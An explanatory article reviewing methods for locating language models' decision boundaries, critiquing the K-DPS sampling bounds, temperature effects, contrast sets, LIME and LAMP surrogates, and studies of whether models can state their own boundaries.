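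With δ = 0.05 and R = 13.82, the bound is about 18. Under the theorem, the error should stay below this bound at least 95 per cent of the time, but it exceeds it about 90 per cent of the time. The assumption about the gap holds, since 8.52 is less than 13.82. The theorem is false for this model for every K from 23 to nearly 30,000.

The proof by Liang and colleagues mistakenly applies Hoeffding's inequality to the highest and second-highest values in the sample. The inequality limits how far the average of many independent values is likely to be from its expected value. The average height of 1,000 people from a large city will be close to the city's average, but the sample will rarely include the city's two tallest residents.

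The proof contains a second mistake. It correctly shows that the chance of missing the best answer is at most ε, but then applies the same bound to the second-best answer, which is less probable and so easier to miss. In the example, ε is 0.5¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹, while the chance of missing the second-best answer is 0.90.

Correcting the second mistake would make the first irrelevant. If the sample contains both of the best answers, the error is zero, so the square-root term isn't needed. If the sample lacks one of them, the proof doesn't bound the error by that term. The important quantity is therefore the chance that all K samples miss an answer of probability p, which is (1 − p)ᴷ.

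Two further results depend on the same argument. Theorem 4.9 puts the average error in the example at no more than about 30, but the real average is about 107. According to Corollary 4.10, the probability of an error of 100 or more is about 10⁻⁵⁹, when it is really about 90 per cent.

Even a correct bound of this form would help little in locating the boundary. If the log-probabilities in a sample covered a range of 100 nats, which is plausible for answers of dozens of tokens, 2,500 samples would give a bound of about 590. Reducing it to 1 would take almost 900 million samples.

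Liang and colleagues describe their measured errors for Llama-3.2-1B as consistent with the 1/√K rate, but their results for the Pythia models don't follow it. At that rate, going from 500 to 750 samples would reduce an error by 18 per cent, but the reported errors fell by more than half, and then to zero at 1,000 samples. An upper bound allows errors to shrink faster, so these results don't contradict one, but they don't support the rate either.

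### A bound that works

Theorem 4.8, added in the revised preprint, starts from the probability that the sample contains both the best answer and at least one other answer whose log-probability is within η nats of the second-best answer's. The second-best answer itself can be that other answer.

If both conditions hold, the sample gives the correct log-probability for the best answer. Its second-best answer can't be more probable than the true second-best, and it is at most η nats below it. The estimated gap is therefore either correct or too large by at most η. If the true gap is Δ, the error in the potential is at most

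(Δ + η)² − Δ² = η(2Δ + η)

Let p₁ be the probability of the best answer and p₂ the total probability of the rivals. The chance that K independent samples miss the best answer is (1 − p₁)ᴷ, and the chance that they miss every rival is (1 − p₂)ᴷ. Both conditions therefore hold with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − p₁)ᴷ − (1 − p₂)ᴷ

This argument is sound. To keep the total chance of failure below δ, it is enough for K to be at least ln(2/δ) divided by the smaller of p₁ and p₂. If the best answer has a probability of 0.02, its close rivals total 0.01 and δ is 0.05, K must be at least ln(40)/0.01, or 369. (Solving the exact expression gives 303.)

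In the earlier counterexample, the second-best answer has a probability of 0.0001 and no close rivals, so finding it with 95 per cent confidence takes about 36,900 samples. If we set η to 5.3 nats, the million improbable answers all count as rivals and 8 samples are enough, but the allowed error is then about 118, the same as the error that occurred. No choice of η gives a useful result here with a few thousand samples.

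The theorem also shows that once the sample contains the best answer, K-DPS can only overestimate the potential, so prompts look further from the boundary than they are. If the sample lacks the best answer, the estimate can also be too low. For example, if the top three answers have probabilities of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.019, the true gap is 0.41 nats. If the sample misses the first answer but includes the other two, the estimated gap is 0.05 nats, and the prompt seems to be almost on the boundary.

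The probabilities p₁ and p₂ must come from the distribution that produced the samples. Liang and colleagues state that their bounds remain valid under top-p sampling because it draws from a subset of the possible answers. This is safe only if the subset includes the answers that matter. If the second-best answer contains a token that top-p sampling discards, sampling will never produce it, although scoring it with the original logits would give the right probability.

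### Checking whether a sample was large enough

A researcher doesn't know p₁ and p₂ in advance, but can check a small sample against a larger one. Liang and colleagues used a larger sample of 20,000, which has at least a 95 per cent chance of containing any given answer with a probability of 0.00015 or more. If the two samples agree, that is good evidence that the smaller one didn't miss a common answer.

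Comparing a smaller sample with one of 20,000 gives much weaker evidence about rarer answers. Suppose the second-best answer in the counterexample has a probability of 0.00001 instead of 0.0001. The sample of 20,000 will miss it 82 per cent of the time, and the smaller sample will usually miss it too. When both miss it, both give a potential of about 191, so the reported error is zero even though the true potential is about 117. Both samples also share any fault in the sampling method, so two top-p samples can agree perfectly even when top-p sampling has excluded the answer from both.

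The probabilities of the sampled answers provide a more direct check on whether the sample contains the two most probable answers. The second-best answer in a sample is never more probable than the true second-best. If its probability is at least 3.7/K, both of the true best answers are at least that probable, and the chance of missing either is at most 5 per cent. For K = 2,500, the threshold is about 0.0015. In the counterexample with 1,000 samples, the threshold is 0.0037, but the sample's second-best answer usually has a probability of 0.0000005, so the sample usually fails the check, as it should. The check works for independent samples from the unmodified distribution and takes no extra computation, because K-DPS already calculates these probabilities.

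An estimate that fails the check may still be right or nearly right, because the sample may contain both answers by luck, or a rival almost as probable as the missing one. Beam search can show that the estimate is wrong by finding an answer that isn't in the sample and is more probable than the sample's second-best. If it finds no such answer, we still don't know whether the estimate is right.

### Long answers

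Measurements in the revised preprint by Liang and colleagues contradict the first version's argument that the best answer has almost all the probability and that even a modest number of samples would therefore hardly ever miss it. They gave four models long-form reasoning and writing prompts, allowed up to about 8,000 tokens per answer, and calculated the probability of the best answer.

| Model | Average length in tokens | Mean probability of the top answer | Samples needed at that probability |
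|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7,505 | 5.86 × 10⁻¹³ | 6.3 trillion |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6,058 | 7.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 52,000 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3,572 | 1.44 × 10⁻³ | 2,600 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1,913 | 8.45 × 10⁻³ | 440 |

The last column gives the minimum number of samples needed for 95 per cent confidence under the simple formula from Theorem 4.8, which is ln(40) divided by the mean probability. The number could be higher if the rivals are improbable. For Llama-3.1-8B, a computer that generates 10,000 tokens per second would need about 150,000 years to draw the samples for one prompt.

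The smaller figures in the table are probably too optimistic for most prompts. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it can't be larger than their average raised to the power of the number of tokens. Liang and colleagues report an average token probability of 0.856 for Llama-3.2-3B. An answer of 3,572 tokens with that average can have a probability of at most about 10⁻²⁴¹, yet the mean in the table is about 10⁻³. A few short or very predictable answers must account for nearly all of that mean. For example, if one prompt in a hundred had a top answer with a probability of 0.144 and the top answers to the rest had probabilities close to zero, the mean would be 0.00144. A few dozen samples would then be enough for that one prompt, but no feasible number would be enough for the other 99.

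At such low probabilities, the most probable answer may also be a very short text. If a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of stopping at once, the empty answer is far more probable than a 7,505-token text with a probability of 5.86 × 10⁻¹³. Yoshida and colleagues used exact searches and found that the empty answer was often the most probable, even for models that rarely write it. The sequence-level boundary could then depend on texts that K-DPS would not find and no user would see.

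Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this limits exact sequence-level boundaries when the model has many plausible ways to continue. They restrict their empirical claims to answers of bounded length, like those in their main experiments. For long open-ended answers, they recommend the token-level version, a version that fixes the beginning of the answer, or one that compares only a short stretch of text.

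Sampling is feasible for short stretches of text because they have much higher probabilities than long ones. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.967, the average for Llama-3.1-8B, the whole stretch has a probability of 0.51, and 8 samples are enough to generate it at least once with 95 per cent confidence.

But each alternative measures a different boundary. Two openings can tie when the complete answers don't, because one opening may have many more continuations than the other. If the beginning is fixed, the boundary applies only to that beginning, and the model may usually start in another way. For example, fixing the first sentence of a refusal would show where the model varies its explanation, but finding where it starts to refuse would require comparing the openings.

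### Does temperature move the boundary?

For a single token, changing the temperature never changes which option is most probable. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits with this property. Liang and colleagues make a similar claim for complete answers. According to their Proposition D.1, changing the temperature from 1 to T preserves the order of the answers, leaves the boundary in place and divides the potential by T².

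A model with two-token answers is enough to test the approximation. Its first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, the three possible second tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. After B, the two possible second tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Sampling at a temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root, then rescales the results at each step so that they add up to 1.

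| Answer | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A and its best continuation | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.5505 × 0.4142 = 0.2280 |
| B and its best continuation | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 0.4495 × 0.6044 = 0.2717 |

The best answer starts with A at a temperature of 1 and with B at a temperature of 2. The two are tied at about 1.16, so the prompt lies on the boundary at that temperature but not at 1 or 2. According to Proposition D.1, the potential should also fall from 0.0048 to 0.0012, but it rises to 0.031.

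The rescaling at each step causes this. At temperature T, the log-probability of an answer y is

ln P_T(y | x) = (1/T) × ln P(y | x) − ln Z₁ − ln Z₂ − …

where Zₜ is the sum, over all possible tokens at step t, of their original probabilities raised to the power 1/T. The first term preserves the order of the answers, but the Z terms can change it, because they depend on the tokens already written. In the example, the second-step sum at a temperature of 2 is 1.71 after A and 1.38 after B, so the answer that starts with A loses more. The proof of Proposition D.1 includes these terms in its formula but ignores them when it compares the answers.

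Researchers who study decoding have known about this since at least 2023, when *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon) called the usual token-by-token method "myopic" and distinguished it from applying a temperature to whole texts. In the paper's example, a model chooses between "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door", each with a probability of 0.3, while irrelevant answers share the remaining 0.1. The first token is therefore "tap" with a probability of 0.6. As the token-by-token temperature approaches zero, the model always starts with "tap" and never answers "close door", although all three actions were equally probable. In the same limit, applying the temperature to whole texts gives each action a probability of one third.

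In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) try to improve a model's reasoning by raising the probability of each complete answer to a power and sampling from the result. They call it a common misconception that this is equivalent to lowering the temperature. In their two-token example, one answer starts with *a* and has a probability of 0.40, and two start with *b* and have 0.25 each. (These add up to 0.9, but rescaling them wouldn't affect the comparison.) Squaring the probability of each complete answer and then adding up the results for each first token gives 0.16 for *a* and 0.125 for *b*, so *a* is the more likely first token. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the probabilities after they have been added up, which gives 0.16 for *a* and 0.25 for *b*, so *b* is more likely.

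The two methods match only if the product of the Z terms is the same for every possible answer, as *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains. This is rarely true of a language model. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) shows that the two methods agree on the last token, which has no later text to consider. Earlier in the answer, the difference depends on how concentrated the probability is among the possible continuations. At low temperatures, the whole-answer method gives more weight than the usual method to tokens with a few highly probable continuations, according to *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026).

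With the usual method, lowering the temperature can also make complete texts more varied. Mattei and Loureiro describe a model that writes two tokens, each with two options. The choice of first token is almost a coin toss. One option makes the second token nearly certain, and the other leads to another coin toss. Over part of the temperature range, lowering the temperature increases variety because the model more often chooses the option that leads to the second coin toss.

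Proposition D.1 is correct for single tokens, and it would be correct for complete answers if the temperature were applied to each answer as a whole. Chatbots normally apply temperature token by token, so a sequence-level map made at a temperature of 1 may not describe the same model at 0.7. The main K-DPS experiments don't depend on the proposition, because Liang and colleagues score all the answers at a temperature of 1. A different temperature may still be useful for finding candidates, since it changes only the chance of finding each answer, provided that the scores come from the original probabilities. But Liang and colleagues also allow scoring at the changed temperature, which can move the boundary.

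### Ties between different wordings

Even an exact potential can be hard to interpret if the two best answers differ only in wording. The two answers were most alike at the prompts nearest the boundary, where they differed by an average of 15 per cent of their length. Liang and colleagues conclude that the two are typically more than trivial variants, but this relies on their mistaken view that prompts with higher potentials are nearer the boundary.

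The average distance rose from 15 per cent for potentials below 0.1 to 20 per cent below 0.5, 23 per cent below 1, 30 per cent below 5 and 32 per cent below 10. Each group includes all the previous ones, so answers to prompts with potentials between 5 and 10 must differ by more than 32 per cent on average. But we can't tell from the averages how many of the closest ties are only between different wordings of the same answer. An average of 15 per cent could come from pairs that all differ by about that much, or from many near-copies and a few completely different answers.

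Edit distance is also a poor guide to meaning. "The library is open." and "The library isn't open." have opposite meanings but differ by only three characters, 13 per cent of the longer sentence. "No." and "It is closed." have almost no text in common but can give the same answer to a question. To find out how many ties involve a change in behaviour, someone would have to sort the pairs by meaning.

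Liang and colleagues propose a filter for near-copies that can use either edit distance or a measure of similar meaning. They distinguish between using it only to inspect or display results and using it to decide which answer counts as second-best. The first use leaves the original potential unchanged because the potential is calculated before filtering, while the second can change the boundary.

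In the second case, Theorem 4.8 still applies, but only rivals that pass the filter count towards p₂. In the library example from the previous section, the filter removed a runner-up with a probability of 0.24 and left one with a probability of 0.10, so finding both the best answer and the runner-up with 95 per cent confidence would take 37 samples instead of 16. The filter also raised the potential by 1.16, and more samples would not reduce that increase. Liang and colleagues call this difference a "coarsening bias" and treat it as a deliberate change in what the method measures.

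The choice of filter affects the result as much as the choice of K. An edit-distance filter with a threshold of 15 per cent would remove "The library isn't open." as a near-copy of "The library is open." and hide the boundary that matters most to a visitor. It would also keep "No." and "It is closed." as separate answers, although they mean the same thing. A filter based on meaning could avoid both mistakes, but it wouldn't give the boundary between meaning classes, which requires the total probability of each meaning. We can estimate those totals, with ordinary sampling error, by counting how often each meaning occurs in the sample. Hoeffding's inequality does apply to these estimates, because the share of samples with a given meaning is an average.

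## How can the boundary near a single input be mapped?

Local methods look only at the area around one input, which is enough for someone who wants to know why a chatbot refused a particular refund. The simplest method is to edit the prompt, run the model again and record which edits change the answer. Other methods fit a simple model to the results to summarise how the output varies near the original prompt.

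### Halving a number

Suppose a shop uses a language model to decide on refunds, and the prompt states how many days ago the customer bought a jacket. The answer is yes for 1 day and no for 65 days. As with the chain of edits described earlier, a researcher can find a crossing by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range. Here every prompt tested is also a natural sentence.

At the middle value, 33 days, the answer is no, so it changes somewhere between 1 and 33. The answer is then yes at 17, 25 and 29, no at 31 and yes at 30, so it changes between 30 and 31 days. The search took eight queries, two for the ends and six for the halvings, while testing every day would take 65. Doubling the range adds one query.

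If the answer were also yes from day 40 to day 50, none of the eight queries would show it. Testing every eighth day first takes nine queries and detects any such stretch that lasts at least eight days. Each interval whose ends have different answers then needs three more queries. Here there are three such intervals, so the total is 18 queries.

Sampling answers makes each test less reliable. If the model answers yes 60 per cent of the time at some value, a single sample gives the less common answer 40 per cent of the time. That can make the search discard the half containing the boundary, and it never returns to a discarded half. A majority vote at that value would need about 65 samples to be right 95 per cent of the time. If the logits are available, label-restricted prediction needs only one query per test.

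### Searching for the smallest edit

Most prompts have no single number to vary, and there are soon too many possible edits to try them all from smallest to largest. Even if a researcher only deletes whole words, there are 161,700 ways to delete three from a 100-word film review.

A search that needs fewer queries deletes each word separately and measures how much the confidence gap shrinks. It then removes words cumulatively, starting with the most influential, until the answer changes, and tries putting each one back. If five deletions are enough, this takes about 110 queries. This search can miss the smallest edit. For example, if a review contains two equally strong words of praise, deleting only one may hardly affect the gap, so both rank low even though deleting both would change the answer.

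A language model can also propose the edits, including replacements that keep the text natural. *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (2026) describes a search that starts from a case a classifier has rejected. At each step, a language model proposes three edits and the program checks the results with the classifier. The program uses its fixed number of language-model calls on the most promising branches. The main aim is to find many different edits that reverse the rejection, and keeping them small is secondary.

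### Contrast sets

An edit that changes a model's answer shows where its boundary is, but not whether the boundary is in the right place. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, tested the boundary's placement with small edits that change the correct answer. For example, they edited a film review so that the film "creates a deep connection" with its audience, where the original said it "fails miserably" to connect.

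They define the local decision boundary around a text x as all the texts within a distance ε of it, together with their correct labels:

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

A contrast set is a sample from this collection. People assign the labels y′, so the definition describes the correct boundary for the task rather than the model's own. A model is consistent on a contrast set if it labels the original and all the edited versions correctly. Adversarial examples are roughly the opposite, since they change the model's answer while the correct answer stays the same.

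Gardner and colleagues let experts decide how far each edited example should be from the original. The experts wrote the edits without looking at a model's outputs, so the sets of examples were not tailored to one model's weaknesses. The sets covered ten existing tests, with up to about 1,000 edited examples for each, and most edits took one to three minutes.

Every model did worse on the edited examples. On film reviews, the accuracy of BERT, an early language model, fell from 93.8 to 84.2 per cent, and it labelled both versions correctly in 77.8 per cent of pairs. On a reading test that involves arithmetic, another model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2. The researchers took four of the tests themselves, using edits that others had written. Their accuracy was 94.3 per cent on the original film reviews and 93.9 per cent on the edited ones. On one reading test, however, their score fell by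 almost 7 points.

BERT's error rates on the film reviews, 6.2 and 15.8 per cent, add up to 22.0, almost exactly the share of pairs with at least one error. If its accuracy on the chosen originals was typical, it hardly ever got both versions wrong, so in nearly all the failed pairs it gave the same label to two reviews with opposite meanings.

Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can show that a model's boundary is misplaced, but not that it is correct. A model that passes may still fail on a neighbouring text that the set doesn't include.

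Researchers have since used language models to write the edits. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to produce 3,000 examples, and people checked 10 per cent of them. But automatic edits can be too easy to classify. In *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024), classifiers often scored higher on GPT-4o's edits than on the original test.

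Edits can also fail to make the intended change. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) tested two language models as judges of edited restaurant reviews. The models rejected 84 per cent of the failed edits, but also half of the edits that were correct according to human labels. Rejecting good edits wastes work, and if the judges tend to reject a particular kind of edit, the remaining edits may be unrepresentative.

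Current models can label every item in some contrast sets correctly. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) tests whether models can distinguish texts that use misogynistic language from texts that only mention or condemn it. A strong language model labelled all 416 items correctly, while simpler classifiers were consistent on at most 82 per cent of pairs. The researchers call the perfect score an optimistic ceiling because the model had a carefully written prompt.

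### Fitting a straight line nearby

A local surrogate summarises many edits at once. The best-known method for building one is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced for classifiers of any kind. LIME deletes random groups of words from a text, records the classifier's probability for each result, and fits a linear model with a coefficient for each word. The fit minimises

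Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f(z) is the classifier's probability for the edited text z, and g(z′) is the linear model's prediction from the list of remaining words. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) falls as the distance D from the original text grows, and σ controls how fast. In one experiment, a classifier sorted messages about Christianity and atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which happened to appear mostly in the atheist messages. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that there may be no faithful linear model if the classifier is highly nonlinear even close to the text.

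The choice of neighbourhood can matter as much as the choice of model. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, found that LIME's lines sometimes followed the overall shape of a boundary instead of the part nearest the case. They instead searched outwards from the case until the label changed, then fitted the surrogate to points sampled around that crossing. On a credit dataset, this raised the surrogate's average agreement with the classifier near each case from 0.67 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021) makes the broader point that the neighbourhood determines what the explanation means. A word's coefficient describes its effect among the edits someone chose to try, and other edits may give a different value.

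### LAMP

Deleting words often leaves a broken text, and the coefficient of one word may explain little. Chen, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *LAMP*, replace the words with the reasons that a language model gives for its answer. The name is short for Local Attribution Mapping Probe. For a film review, the method works as follows:

1. Ask the model for the probability that the review is positive, along with five reasons, called factors, and a number for the importance of each. Do this ten times.
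2. Ask the model to condense the resulting 50 factors into five, then to give a weight for each of these five.
3. Change each weight by a small random amount. Put the review, the five factors and the new weights into a prompt, and ask for the probability again. Do this 50 times.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the probability from the weights.

The surrogate's prediction is

p̂ = β₁w₁ + β₂w₂ + … + β₅w₅

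where wᵢ is the weight of factor i and βᵢ is its coefficient. The fit minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, that discourages large coefficients. (In Chen and colleagues' conference slides, the fit has no penalty.) If the coefficient for "weak acting" is −0.4, raising its weight by 0.1 lowers the predicted probability by 4 percentage points.

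LAMP needs no logits, so it also works on models that are available only through an API. But it uses the probability that the model writes in its answer, which may differ from the label's probability calculated from the logits. If a model writes only multiples of 0.05, smaller changes may not show up.

Chen and colleagues call the function from weights to probabilities a decision surface. With two labels, the boundary is where this probability is 0.5.

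The weights should change enough to affect the answer, but not so much that the surface curves noticeably. Chen and colleagues approximate the surrogate's average squared error when each weight changes by at most δ:

error(δ) = ‖H‖²δ⁴/36 + σ²/(nδᵈ)

H is a table of numbers that describes the curvature, ‖H‖ is its overall size, σ² is the variance of the random noise, n is the number of changed prompts and d is the number of factors. The curvature term grows with δ and the noise term shrinks. Their sum is smallest at

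δ* = (9dσ² / n‖H‖²)^(1/(4+d))

The researchers estimate the curvature from the model's answers and discard any prompts with changes larger than δ*. With five factors, they estimate 15 curvature values and five slopes from about 50 noisy answers, so their estimate of ‖H‖ may be quite inaccurate. This has little effect on δ* because the exponent is only 1/9. Doubling ‖H‖ reduces δ* by just 14 per cent.

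### How linear is the surface?

Chen and colleagues tested four models on three tasks. The models classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, machine-written texts from HateBenchSet as hateful or not, and Pseudo-Harmful prompts as harmless or controversial. Pseudo-Harmful prompts sound harmful enough that chatbots may wrongly refuse them. The table gives the average R², the share of the variation in the reported probabilities that the linear model accounts for.

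| Model | IMDB | Pseudo-Harmful | HateBenchSet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Mistral Large | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Even in the best case, the linear model leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. An ordinary linear fit of five unrelated weights to 50 random answers has an average R² of about 0.10 by chance alone, so the values below 0.2 are weak evidence of any relation. LIME had a higher R² than LAMP in seven of the twelve combinations, but it uses many more coefficients, which makes a close fit easier.

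Chen and colleagues reply that a low R² often means that the surface is flat. If the reported probability stays near 0.98 whatever the weights, a flat surrogate is accurate, but there is almost no variation for it to explain. Their results partly support this. For all four models and all three tasks, R² was higher when the reported probability was between 0.2 and 0.8 than when it was closer to 0 or 1. For Gemini on IMDB reviews, the averages were 0.58 and 0.26. But R² in the middle range still varied from 0.22 to 0.59, so flatness can't explain all of the poor fits. The rest could come from curvature or random variation in the answers. Repeating the same prompt with unchanged weights would show how much is random.

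They also tested 529 surrogates for curvature and found no significant evidence of it in 466, or 88 per cent. After excluding 34 surrogates with an R² of zero, they put the share at about 94 per cent, which is correct only if none of those 34 were among the 466. The test can miss curvature when the answers are noisy.

Chen and colleagues concluded in their 2025 preprint that many language models have locally linear decision landscapes. In the abstract of the 2026 version, they claim only that the linear approximations agree overall with human judgments, which is closer to what the R² values support.

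### Rewritten texts and expert judgments

Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their slides that the surrogate might work only for artificial changes to the weights. To check, they asked a language model to rewrite each text to reflect different weights, so that a "thoroughly uninteresting" comedy became "somewhat engaging". The model under test then gave a probability and new weights for the rewritten text. The researchers put those weights into the original surrogate and compared its prediction with the reported probability.

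The average squared error ranged from 0.004 to 0.076, or a typical error of about 7 to 28 percentage points. LAMP had a lower error than LIME in all twelve combinations, and than SHAP, another method based on individual words, in ten. The correlation between predicted and reported probabilities ranged from 0.70 to 0.99.

This is better evidence than the linear fit alone, but the high correlations may mostly reflect differences between the original texts. Suppose half the reviews start with a probability of 0.95 and half with 0.05, and rewriting changes each by only a few percentage points. Repeating the original probability would then give a correlation close to 1 without using the factors. Chen and colleagues compared LAMP with always predicting 0.5, guessing at random and using only the surrogate's constant term, but not with repeating each text's original probability.

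The surrogate also receives weights that the model outputs in the same answer as the new probability. An accurate prediction may therefore show only that the weights and the probability are consistent with each other. A stricter test would predict the probability from the intended change to the text, before querying the model about the rewritten version.

A surrogate that fits more closely doesn't always predict more accurately. On Qwen3-8B, LAMP had an average R² of 0.41, against 0.26 for a surrogate based on Integrated Gradients, a method that requires access to the model's internal calculations. But on rewritten texts, LAMP's squared error was higher (0.037 against 0.006), though the difference was not statistically significant.

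Human evaluators also judged whether each coefficient had the expected sign. For example, praise for the acting should raise the probability that a review is positive. Agreement ranged from 60 to 84 per cent on the three text tasks. Guessing would give 50 per cent if every coefficient has an expected sign.

For a medical test, Chen and colleagues used 13 published gastroenterology case reports and the judgments of three specialists. Agreement with the specialists was 70 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini, 65 for Claude, 62 for Gemini and 46 for Mistral. The specialists agreed with one another 64 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that the coefficients of GPT and Claude match each physician more closely than the physicians match one another, but this conclusion is fragile because there were so few cases. If each case had five factors, there would be only 65 coefficients, and the margin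 of error would be far larger than the one-point difference between Claude and the physicians.

### Did the stated factors cause the answer?

Suppose a model classifies a film review as positive because the text contains "8/10", but names the plot, the acting and the humour as its reasons. LAMP then adds these three factors to the prompt with different weights. If the model's reported probability rises and falls with the weights, the linear fit may be excellent even though the factors had no part in the original answer. Deleting "8/10" would change that answer, but rewriting the sentences about the acting would not.

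This can happen because the original prompt contained no list of weights. LAMP adds one, leaving the review unchanged, and measures how the model responds. A good fit helps predict what happens when someone tells the model to give one factor more importance, but it doesn't show how the model reached its first answer. Agreement with physicians doesn't show this either, because a model can state medically sensible reasons without having used them.

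Chen and colleagues say they study whether the model behaves consistently with its stated reasons, not whether those reasons are causally correct. Elsewhere in the preprint, they call the factors "bona-fide control dials", which is reasonable for prompts that include the weights but unproven for the original text.

A researcher could test the causal claim by changing what the review says about one stated factor, then asking only for a label in a new conversation that mentions no factors or weights. For comparison, the researcher could make edits of similar size to parts of the review that the model didn't mention. If both kinds of edit changed the label equally often, there would be little reason to think that the stated factors affected the label more than the other parts did.

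### The crossing may be outside the neighbourhood

A linear surrogate can accurately describe the area around a case without reaching the boundary. Suppose a model reports a probability of 0.90, each weight changes by at most 0.1, and the absolute values of the surrogate's five coefficients add up to 1.4. The surrogate's prediction can then fall by at most 0.14, to 0.76. Extending it to the boundary at 0.5 requires assuming that the model's response stays linear far beyond the tested weights.

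A wider neighbourhood may include the boundary crossing but also brings in more curvature, while a narrower one makes the slopes harder to measure. For the same number of queries and the same noise, halving the range of the weights doubles the uncertainty in each coefficient. The formula for δ* doesn't fully account for this, because it minimises the error in the predicted probability rather than in the coefficients that people read as the explanation.

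Laugel and colleagues' approach for numerical data avoids the long extrapolation. To adapt it to text, a researcher could first find two neighbouring versions that get different answers, then fit the surrogate to edits around that pair, so the sample would probably include both answers. The coefficients would describe that crossing rather than the original text, and a different crossing might give different coefficients.

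LAMP takes 62 queries per text: ten for the initial explanations, one to condense the factors, one for the new weights and 50 for the changed prompts. Chen and colleagues shorten the wait by sending the 50 prompts at the same time, and receive the answers in about 1.2 seconds on average, but explaining 1,000 reviews would still take 62,000 queries. Repeatedly halving a number's range to find the boundary takes far fewer queries, but they have to be sent one at a time because each depends on the previous answer.

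## Can a model say where its own boundary lies?

Local methods find a boundary by running the model on many edited inputs. Asking the model where its boundary lies would take one query, and the answer is easier to check than the stated reasons that LAMP relies on. If a model answers that it would have allowed the refund if the customer had bought the jacket 20 days ago, a researcher can change the purchase date to match and run the prompt again. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) introduced this check for counterfactuals that a model writes about its own answers. Whether the counterfactuals passed depended heavily on the model and the dataset.

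The check shows whether an edit changes the answer, but not whether a smaller edit would have been enough. If the model's real limit is 30 days, a customer who is told that one day would have been soon enough learns almost nothing about that limit. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) therefore also measures how much larger each edit was than it needed to be.

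### Mapping every case first

Finding the smallest edit that works requires knowing the model's answer to every possible case. Mayne and colleagues made this feasible by building three small datasets, each with every combination of a few features:

- **Income:** 80 ages and 24 levels of education, or 1,920 people. The model says whether each earned more than $50,000 a year in 2018.
- **House prices:** 20 floor areas, 5 numbers of bedrooms, 4 of bathrooms and 4 of floors, or 1,600 houses. The model says whether each cost more than $1.5 million in 2015.
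- **Heart disease:** 11 ages, 2 sexes, 8 blood pressures and 11 cholesterol levels, or 1,936 patients. The model says whether each has the disease.

It doesn't matter whether these answers are true, because the study concerns the model's own boundary.

The researchers tested seven models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. For each case, the model gave its answer and then, in the same conversation, revised the case so that it would have given the other answer. The researchers then looked up what the model had answered when it saw the revised case in a separate conversation, which was possible because the first step had already covered every case.

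The researchers used two prompts to request a revision. In the unconstrained prompt, they asked only for a revision that would change the answer. In the minimal prompt, they asked for the smallest such revision, so that the revised case would fall "just the other side of your internal decision boundary", and explained how they would measure its size.

Let f(z) be the model's answer to a case z, and let z′ be the revised case. The edit is valid if

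f(z′) ≠ f(z).

Validity is the share of cases for which the model's edit is valid. The size of an edit is its Gower distance, which averages the change over the p features:

d(z, z′) = (1/p) × Σₖ |zₖ − z′ₖ| / (maxₖ − minₖ)

Each change counts as a fraction of that feature's range. The distance is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if every feature moves from one end of its range to the other. The minimal counterfactual, z*, is the nearest case to which the model gives the other answer, and the excess distance is

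d(z, z′) − d(z, z*).

Mayne and colleagues averaged the excess distance over valid edits only.

### One house, two edits

In one published example, DeepSeek-R1 70B valued a house with 8,000 square feet, 1 bedroom, 4 bathrooms and 3 floors at more than $1.5 million. Given the unconstrained prompt, it changed the house to 2,000 square feet, 1 bedroom, 2 bathrooms and 2 floors. The area changed by 6,000 out of a range of 9,500 (0.632), the bathrooms by 2 out of 3 (0.667) and the floors by 1 out of 3 (0.333), while the number of bedrooms stayed the same. The sum of these changes, 1.632, divided by the four features gives a distance of 0.408.

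Suppose that the model's answer for this house first changes when the area falls to 6,500 square feet, an edit with a distance of 0.039. Changing the number of bedrooms, bathrooms or floors by even one would give a distance of at least 0.0625, so the 6,500-square-foot house is the minimal counterfactual. The model's edit then overshoots by 0.408 − 0.039, or about 0.37. It shows only that a far smaller house would be cheaper, which the user presumably knew.

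Now suppose the minimal prompt leads the model to reduce only the area, to 7,500 square feet. The distance is 0.013, a third of what is needed, and the answer is still "above". The edit is invalid, and a user who trusted it would wrongly think that a reduction of 500 square feet was enough to change the answer.

### Too far or not far enough

The table gives averages over the seven models, calculated from the published results.

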